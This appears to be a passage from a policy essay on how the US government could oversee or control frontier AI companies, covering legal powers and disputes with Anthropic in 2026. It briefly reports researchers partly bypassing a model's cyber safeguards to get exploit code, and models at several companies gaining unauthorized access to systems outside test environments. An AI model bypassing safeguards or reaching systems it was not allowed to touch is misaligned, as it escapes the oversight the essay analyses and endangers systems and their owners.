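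According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic had set a factor of two as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed it, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic was unsure whether the threshold had been crossed, so a government that relied on the public version would have been more confident than the people who had the data.

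The law does little to correct this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments generally lack basic information about internal deployment, because most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system to outsiders. Still, an intelligence agency may know about a model that the public has never seen. Field and colleagues note that when their participants spoke of withheld models, they usually meant models withheld from the public, not necessarily from the government. Seven participants thought that governments might stop companies from keeping such models to themselves, and one predicted that "the FBI would raid them".

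### Can a lead of a few months be decisive?

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* challenged the idea that a gradual takeoff keeps power spread among many developers. Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's view that the AI transition will be like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Growth during the industrial revolution was continuous, yet a country with weapons several decades ahead of its enemy's had an enormous advantage. If a 30-year lead was decisive then, the equivalent is three years in a transition 10 times faster and less than four months in one 100 times faster. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff.

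The argument works because a fixed lead in time covers more progress as progress speeds up. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and we again measure capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. If the rival follows the same path at the same speed, it reaches each level three months after the leader. The table shows how far ahead the leader is at different speeds, and how short the lead would have to become to keep the capability gap at its starting size.

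| Time per doubling | Doublings in three months | Leader's task length compared with rival's | Lead that would keep the ratio at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3 months |
| 3 months | 1 | 2 times | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 3 | 8 times | 2 weeks |
| 1 week | 13 | 8,192 times | 3.5 days |

The table shows how the leader and its rival could look almost equal for years and then suddenly diverge. The last row is not a forecast, since progress may well hit some limit before then, and the table doesn't establish how large a ratio would be decisive.

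Kokotajlo later judged one of the essay's key arguments flawed. Its weakest assumption seems to be that the lead stays the same length. Followers learn from leaders when employees change jobs, researchers publish or leak methods, and rivals train their models on the outputs of better ones. OpenAI was ahead for a time after its speed-up in 2024, but Anthropic then passed it. Theft can shorten a lead much faster. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself. But when capability doubles every month, these channels would have to cut a three-month lead to two weeks to keep the ratio between the leader's and followers' capabilities steady. Internal deployment would close some of them, because rivals can't buy the leader's best research tool or learn from its outputs.

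States can also use chip sales records and power use to find the main sites for frontier training, which needs large numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But they can't tell from power use what the chips are doing. A data centre may draw about as much electricity when it runs automated AI researchers as when it answers customers' questions, and an intelligence explosion driven by software needs no new buildings. Officials can therefore use these records to work out where to go and whom to ask, but they have to go inside to learn what a site is running.

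The American government can send officials into an American AI company, though this only helps if they arrive before the company can use its lead. Foreign governments have less access. The Chinese government has to learn about an American laboratory from spies, public information or whatever the American government chooses to share, and a few months of hidden progress there might matter a great deal to it.

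### How far the premises on speed and visibility hold today

Important capabilities have come before decisive ones. By the end of 2026, AI had transformed parts of mathematics and was probably speeding up its own development, but no company could overrule its government. Nobody knows how much time remains. It could be little more than a year if the AI Futures Project is right, or well over a decade if Erdil's median estimate is correct. I think governments should plan for the shorter period, since even Erdil gives it a substantial chance.

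Governments can also see that something important is happening. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, and urged governments to act. National news outlets covered METR's finding about Anthropic the day it came out. But officials may still not know how good a company's best internal model is, or whether its last improvement came from a one-off fix or from AI improving itself.

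METR's work at Anthropic suggests that a few capable people with good access can learn much of this. The work took eleven weeks, which is quick enough at today's pace, but if capability doubled every month, it would double more than twice in that time. Anthropic also invited them and decided what they could publish. A government can't count on being invited, so it may need the legal power to demand access.

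## What legal powers could the United States use to control an AI company?

The US president can already demand information from companies for national defence, and officials have several other powers that apply to AI developers. Congress wrote nearly all of these powers to deal with other matters, such as steel, patents or exports of sensitive goods, so it is often uncertain how far they extend.

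### The Defense Production Act

The broadest of these laws is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which dates from the Korean War. The least controversial way to use it on AI companies is to require information from them, which would give the government visibility, the lowest rung of the ladder. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that the Biden administration used Title VII of the Act to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. President Trump rescinded the order that required those reports, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out in 2026 that the power behind it remains. A new order could go out within days and might give officials much of the information that METR saw at Anthropic.

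Title I is more forceful. It allows priority orders, which put the government at the front of the queue for something the company already sells, such as access to a model (part of operational integration). Agencies regularly place such orders, including for software, and a company usually has two or three weeks to accept or reject one.

Title I also lets the president force a company to accept new contracts, and he can allocate its services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

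The strength of the government's case depends largely on whether it orders an existing product or a new one. Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied", unless the department directs otherwise. If a company sells its model on condition that nobody uses it for mass surveillance, and the Pentagon orders it without that condition, the government would argue that the model is the same and only the terms of sale have changed. The company would reply that it has never sold an unrestricted model. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is certain to win, though the breadth of the statute may favour the government. An order to retrain the model so that it stops refusing such work would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The company could also argue that such an order violates its freedom of speech by making it express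 values it rejects.

Managers who wilfully disobey an order risk a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The company would therefore probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which a judge can do within days. But the government may not need to win in court if the threat alone changes the company's mind.

The Act does not let the government take ownership of a company. It originally let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The remaining powers are also temporary, and they lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moved the next expiry date to December 11, 2026. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, according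 to the law firm Haynes Boone. A House committee has voted 41–0 for a bill that would limit priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters, although a president can declare a national emergency without anyone's approval.

### Export controls

The United States can use export-control law to take a model off the market in a day. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need a licence before they go abroad or reach a foreign national inside the United States. It normally makes rules for a whole industry, but it can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, these letters are private, and the department has often used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment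 to particular customers in China.

In June 2026 one of these letters, an example of conditional permission on the ladder, barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The company could not separate out its foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the department lifted the restrictions 18 days later, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

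The legal basis is open to challenge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had earlier tried to control model weights but never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it doesn't have that power yet. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the department's authority. Courts have less room than usual to review such cases because Congress exempted these controls from the statute under which judges ordinarily review agency decisions.

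Even a lawful order would not stop the company from training the model in the United States. But the June letter initially covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and a laboratory with many foreign researchers might have to stop much of its work under such an order. Export controls do not apply to published information, so the government cannot use them to recall a model whose weights anyone can download.

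### Government contracts and supply-chain exclusion

The government can attach conditions to anything it buys. Rozenshtein reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that, within 180 days, all its AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". A condition like this gives an agency more say over the models it uses, but no say over the company's other business. A company that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract.

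A supply-chain-risk designation makes it more expensive for a company to turn the government down. Two statutes allow such a designation, and Quartz (2026) reports that the Pentagon used both against an American company for the first time in March 2026. Section 3252 of title 10 protects sensitive military systems from sabotage by an "adversary". Other agencies can also use the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Under either statute, the head of the agency must find in writing that the action is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires the agency to notify Congress, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The 2018 Act normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, but in an urgent case the agency can act at once and explain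 later. The supplier then has 60 days to challenge the action in the federal appeals court in Washington.

The D.C. Circuit took a broad view of the 2018 Act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that a company's own restrictions on its model could amount to a supply-chain risk, partly because they had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. On that reading, an agency could probably exclude any developer whose model refuses some of its requests. The ruling may not last, however. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, and Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear the case.

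An excluded company loses its government work, including work it does through other contractors. According to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), Anthropic maintains that a section 3252 designation cannot affect how those contractors use its model for their other customers. Exclusion is useful for control mostly as a threat, because carrying it out gives the state no say over the model and ends the state's own access to it.

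### Secrecy orders and emergency economic powers

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency objects to publication, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts for a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. Around 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. Inventors can claim compensation. The power is narrow because it depends on a patent application. AI companies generally keep their weights and best training methods as trade secrets, which need no application, so a secrecy order might cover a new chip design but probably not a frontier model.

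The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 works much faster. Once the president declares an emergency over a largely foreign threat, he can immediately block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He could cut an AI company off from a Chinese customer or freeze a foreign investor's shares, which is again conditional permission. But the Act does not cover purely domestic dealings, and it lets the president confiscate property only if the property is foreign and the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack. Judges may also read the Act narrowly. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of the tariffs Trump had imposed under it, and Rozenshtein expects courts to be similarly sceptical of ambitious uses of the DPA.

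### Can a president seize a company without Congress?

In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills a few hours before a strike was due to begin. The United States was fighting in Korea, and Truman argued the army needed steel. The owners sued. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had rejected a seizure power for labour disputes in 1947. The Defense Production Act still contained its requisition power, but Truman's lawyers said the procedure was too slow for the crisis.

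Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become the standard test of presidential power. That power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. If Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on events. If Congress has expressly or implicitly refused to authorize it, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb". Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category. A priority order under the DPA would have congressional authorization. An order to seize an AI company without statutory authority would probably fall into the lowest category, since Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953 and has not restored it.

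Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, an old seizure statute that is still in force, lets the president order "articles or materials" for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that fails to deliver. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and no court has decided whether a trained model is an article.

### What would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, including when it nationalizes a company. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, so model weights probably qualify. But if a statute authorizes the taking, the owner usually cannot block it and has to sue for payment afterwards.

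The government may not have to compensate a company for softer forms of control. When a rule limits what owners can do with their property, courts generally apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They weigh how much the owner loses, how far the rule upsets the expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government has taken. Penn Central owned Grand Central Terminal and wanted to build a tower of more than fifty storeys on top of it. The tower would have brought in at least $3 million a year in rent, but the city refused permission because the station was a landmark. The company got no compensation, partly because it could still run the station at a profit.

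Suppose a new safety rule delays an AI company's latest model by six months and costs it $10 billion of the $60 billion it expected to earn. The company would probably lose a takings claim under *Penn Central*, because it can still sell its older models and it invested in an industry that everyone expected governments to regulate. If officials took a copy of the weights instead, its claim would be much stronger. A government that wants control without paying much compensation therefore has good reason to prefer soft nationalization.

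### Why a seized company might be worth little

Courts usually set compensation at the market value on the day of the taking. Much of an AI company's market value comes from models it has not built yet, and building them depends on researchers, whom the government cannot take. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, so they can resign. If investors value a company at $500 billion but its chips, buildings and existing models are worth only $100 billion, a government that pays the full price and then loses the best researchers may soon own something worth not much more than $100 billion.

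jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, argues from experience on the technical side of a frontier laboratory that this is a serious risk. There is no fixed recipe for a leading model, and a handful of people know what makes the difference. Many of them are already rich, and California does not enforce agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. Meta hired researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and, when jhallard wrote in early 2026, had still not regained a place among the top American laboratories.

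The essay describes an imaginary company that the government forces to retrain its model. Staff work more slowly, and three or four key people leave within a month. Investors become worried, and the government supports the company financially in return for board seats and more classified work. By the end, the state controls a company that is no longer at the frontier. Seizing only one model would have worked little better, because jhallard expects such a model to fall behind within a quarter.

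Every step in this scenario could go differently. Researchers might accept state control in a war, or find that the government has put every competitor under similar control. The argument also weakens as AI does more of the research. In 2025, a company that lost its best people would have had little left besides a data centre and an ageing model. But if a company's models can do most of the work of building their successors, whoever seizes the weights and chips also gets much of the research workforce, provided the models obey.

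### What can the law do when Congress acts?

In July 1918, during World War I, Congress passed a resolution that let President Wilson take over the telephone and telegraph systems. Wilson signed it on July 16, and the postmaster general took control on August 1. Existing managers stayed on. The president set the compensation, and an owner who thought it too low could accept 75% of the sum and sue for more. The Supreme Court upheld federal control in 1919, and the government had returned the lines to the companies by August of that year.

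A telephone network was well suited to nationalization because it stayed in place, nobody could copy it, and it remained useful without a new invention every few months. Even so, the government depended on the network's workers. When thousands of telephone operators in New England went on strike in April 1919, they shut down most of the region's service and won a pay rise within a week. An AI company's existing models might keep running during a similar strike, but work on new models could stop while competitors abroad continued theirs.

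The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further, giving the government a monopoly on fissile material and the plants that produced it. The act also restricted all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power. Even people who discovered such information independently could not lawfully publish it until officials cleared it. Anyone who passed it on with intent to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Congress did not let private companies own reactors until 1954.

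Congress passed this law within a year of Hiroshima, but its task was easier than it would be with AI. The government had built the plants during the war and already owned them, so it had few shareholders to compensate. Bomb-makers need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, since model weights are easy to copy. Most of the important knowledge about bombs was also secret from the start, whereas the basic methods of AI are in thousands of published papers.

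A similar law for AI would also face a stronger free-speech challenge. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case when others published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether Congress can make an idea secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

### A company that refuses to hand over its weights

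Suppose intelligence officials believe a new model can break into military networks and ask for a copy of the weights, but the company refuses. The government would probably start with the measures that have the fewest drawbacks for itself. The times given here are rough guesses.

| Step | Time | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for access under the voluntary review scheme | Days | A chance to test the model before release |
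| Offer a contract, or threaten to end existing ones | Weeks | A copy in a secure facility, if the company agrees |
| Demand information under Title VII of the DPA | Weeks | Test results and details of how the company protects the weights |
| Send an export-control letter | Days | An end to foreign access |
| Place an order under Title I of the DPA | Weeks, plus time in court | Priority use of the model, and perhaps the weights |
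| Ask Congress for a new law | Weeks to a year | The weights, and the company too if Congress wishes |

The voluntary scheme comes from a June 2026 executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the scheme gives agencies up to 30 days with a new model, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. Wilson Sonsini notes that the order doesn't address how the government might obtain a model from a developer that declines. The order also states that it gives no power to create a compulsory licence, though the law firm Ropes & Gray thinks voluntary schemes like this tend to become expectations.

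A demand for information comes closer to getting the government the weights, and officials could try to argue that weights are themselves information. But the Biden order required companies to report who held the weights and how they were protected, not to hand them over. An export-control letter would put the company under financial pressure without giving the government a copy. Excluding the company as a supply-chain risk would be a poor choice because the government wants more access to the model. A secrecy order would not apply, and emergency economic powers would cover only the company's foreign dealings.

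The decisive dispute would probably be over Title I. The government could argue that it is not asking for a new product, because the weights already exist. The company could answer that it sells access to its model and has never supplied the weights to anyone, which fits the rule about items not supplied fairly well. That defence would be weaker if the company already let cloud providers or other agencies run the model in their own data centres. The Commerce Department could still direct the company to accept the order, and a court would then have to decide whether the statute allows that.

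If the president thought there was no time for any of this, he could send officials to copy the company's model weights, then defend the decision in court afterwards. *Youngstown* suggests the company might well win. The steel companies in that 1952 case got their mills back intact after eight weeks. An AI company might win a judgment and compensation, but it could never be sure that the government had deleted every copy of the weights.

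## What did the US government do when AI models became a security concern in 2026?

In 2026 the US government used two of these powers against Anthropic. The Pentagon excluded the company as a supply-chain risk in March, and the Commerce Department restricted two of its models in June. President Trump also set up a voluntary review of new models and had six companies sign a safety accord. These events help test the claim that states will take charge in time, because officials had to respond to a commercial model that alarmed them, and most of the dates are public.

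### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first dispute was over who decides how the military may use a model. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a later court opinion. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

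The president told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The Pentagon said it was worried that a supplier might change or disable a model soldiers were relying on. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to alter the model's weights and guardrails. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and told the court that it had no remote "kill switch".

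Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. She had already temporarily blocked the designation and the president's instruction to other agencies. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, reports that Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims.

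The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other statute on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. They also found that the lack of a kill switch did not settle the matter, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The military could avoid unwelcome changes only by keeping the old version, and the judges wrote that it could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage, and that the majority's reading would force the company that replaced Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

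Both rulings can stand because the two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently, but the judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the majority in Washington found that they had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) confirms that Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeal decision. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on November 20. Morse expects the request to succeed because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

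The dispute is mixed evidence for the premise that companies cannot resist. The Pentagon went from a demand to a removal order in ten days, but it never got the contract term it wanted from Anthropic, and losing the Pentagon's business didn't ruin the company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked late-September prospectus for a stock-market listing laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because OpenAI was willing to take over. A government with several capable suppliers doesn't need to control each of them. If one company were far ahead of the rest, excluding it would harm the military much more, and the company could refuse more easily.

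### From Mythos to a voluntary review

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April alarmed the rest of the government. The company presented the model as a breakthrough in finding and exploiting software flaws, and limited access to selected partners in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. The company therefore made the first decision to keep the model from the public. Because officials learned of the danger from the company's announcement, the episode is weaker support for the premise that governments notice such dangers than it would be if they had found it themselves.

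Anthropic's statement *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) describes ten weeks of close work with the government on its response, so the work would have begun around April 21. Cyber, science, Treasury and Commerce officials took part, as did the security agencies. The White House withdrew a draft order on May 21, and the president signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2.

Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, leads the development of a classified benchmark that officials use to decide whether a system counts as a "covered frontier model". The voluntary 30-day review then takes place before "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, get access to such a model. The Congressional Research Service lists August 1 as the deadline for both the benchmark and the scheme's rules, and notes that the order provided no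 new money.

Whether a model is covered depends on its ability in cyber operations. That test follows naturally from Mythos, but it is narrow, because a model could be far better at automating AI research or designing viruses than at hacking and fall outside the scheme. A model that is very good at one kind of technical work is often good at others, so the benchmark might cover most dangerous models anyway. But it would be the wrong measure of how fast a company was improving its AI.

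The order's disclaimer of compulsory licensing and "preclearance" limits what officials can do under the order, but not their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model ten days later without breaching the disclaimer.

On June 5 the president issued a separate memorandum on national security. It directed agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to national-security staff, and to ensure that the systems they adopted were "steerable, and controllable". Two days earlier, Hegseth had refused to reconsider the exclusion of Anthropic, while other parts of the government were working with the company on how to handle its newest models. Different departments wanted different things from the same company, although the argument for state control tends to treat the state as one actor.

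### Why a ban on foreign users became a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both versions used the same underlying model, so anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

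Researchers at Amazon partly bypassed them by prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, after officials learned of the report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its directive, which barred foreign nationals from both models even inside the United States.

Anthropic turned off both models for everyone because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals in the United States and cut off Americans abroad. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and Just Security said the same of its breadth.

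Outsiders can't easily judge whether the danger justified this. The government did not publish the directive or its reasons. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the single demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that NSA reviewers shared Amazon's concern. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hindering defensive work. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government acted very quickly on weak evidence. Doing so repeatedly may make it harder for a government to persuade people when it has good evidence of a danger.

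On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a group of approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

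The government got commitments from Anthropic as well as a software fix. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with officials on how to release current and future models. In its own statement, Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff, and significant computing power for government testing and research. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

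In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order that disclaimed any requirement for approval.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI's next release suggested that the directive had affected more than one company. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone and had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities in advance. At the government's request, it instead launched the model on June 26 as a preview for a small group of partners, and it told officials beforehand which partners were taking part. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to release the model generally as soon as possible. Axios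 reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

No public order required OpenAI to wait those 12 days. It may have agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. It may also have thought a short delay was sensible for a model with strong hacking skills, or wanted to keep the goodwill of an important customer. The government delayed a leading model by asking, which is close to the informal method Herd had predicted.

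The rules that were supposed to make such requests predictable are secret. In late July, it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). The White House met its August 1 deadline but would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On August 4, officials met with top technology companies.

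The framework exempts lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This spares developers who publish their weights a review that many could hardly afford. But a review before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall published weights. The exemption would be a serious gap if open models caught up with the ones that alarmed the government in April.

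Secrecy also favours the companies that have been told the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the text published. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. A company would need to know this before giving an allied government early access.

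### The September accord

By August 6, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported incidents in which their models exploited or reached systems outside a test environment. Anthropic disclosed its fourth case in September. These incidents raised a different problem from the Amazon report because the models had gained unauthorized access during the companies' own tests, without an outside attacker misusing them.

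The president's response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not access other systems in unintended ways.
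2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

None of these layers gives the government a role. If an auditor finds that a model has evaded its monitoring, the auditor reports to the board, and the accord creates no legal duty to tell a government agency. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord leaves room to turn the measures into law later. Amodei said it was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

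On the same day, opponents in Congress blocked a bill that would have made review mandatory. Trump signed another executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name gives the government no additional control over developers.

The accord also covers training, which the earlier measures had mostly left alone. The June order deals with models that are about to be released, and the export directive dealt with two models that were already out. Of these measures, the accord comes closest to covering the dangerous period before release, but it is also the one that leaves the companies to supervise themselves.

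### De facto licensing or self-regulation?

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step created such a system, but says the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it. Conner thinks the review is voluntary in name only because companies know what the government did to Anthropic.

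Conner accepts that the June restrictions may have been legitimate, but objects to a president restricting models alone and in secret. For example, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or delay one company's model while clearing a competitor's. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

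The other reading is that the government briefly intervened in an emergency and then went back to self-regulation. The president disclaimed licensing in his order, no statute requires developers to submit models, and the controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks. In September, after a series of accidents that could easily have justified tougher rules, the president asked the companies to police themselves, which suggests he did not want a licensing system.

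Conner's reading fits the events of June and July better. Needing an official's approval to sell a product is much like needing a licence, whatever the government calls it. But a normal licensing system has published criteria and deadlines, and applicants can usually appeal. Without these, companies have less protection from arbitrary decisions, and the government has weaker grounds for demanding compliance, since a developer that ignored a request might not be breaking any law. A leading company could test the government's authority by declining review, releasing its model anyway and waiting for a letter from the Commerce Department, but OpenAI chose not to do so in June.

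The self-regulation reading fits September, and it also fits what happened inside the companies throughout the year. The two readings are compatible because they mostly concern different decisions. In the summer of 2026, the government could delay the sale of a model, but companies still decided which models to train and how to use them internally.

### How long did each response take?

This table lists the response delays in the public record. Delays measured from Mythos are ranges that allow for any starting date in April.

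| Response | Alarm or trigger | Date of the response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to remove Claude from Pentagon systems | Demand to Anthropic, February 24 | March 6 | 10 days, plus up to 180 for removal |
| Executive Order 14409 | Mythos, April | June 2 | 5–9 weeks |
| Export directive | Mythos, April | June 12 | 6–10 weeks |
| Export directive | Release of Fable 5, June 9 | June 12 | 3 days |
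| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's briefing before release | June 26 | None after release |
| Review framework | Mythos, April | About August 1 | 13–17 weeks |
| Voluntary accord | Incidents at three companies, reported by August 6 | September 29 | About 8 weeks |
| Law requiring review | Mythos, April | None by September 29 | More than 5 months |

The export directive appears twice because its delay depends on the date it is measured from. By one measure the delay was three days, much shorter than the month in the earlier invented example. But the government's warning began in April, when Mythos alarmed it, and officials took six to ten weeks from then to restrict a model of that kind. Even this may be too short, since Anthropic must have known something about Mythos's abilities before announcing them.

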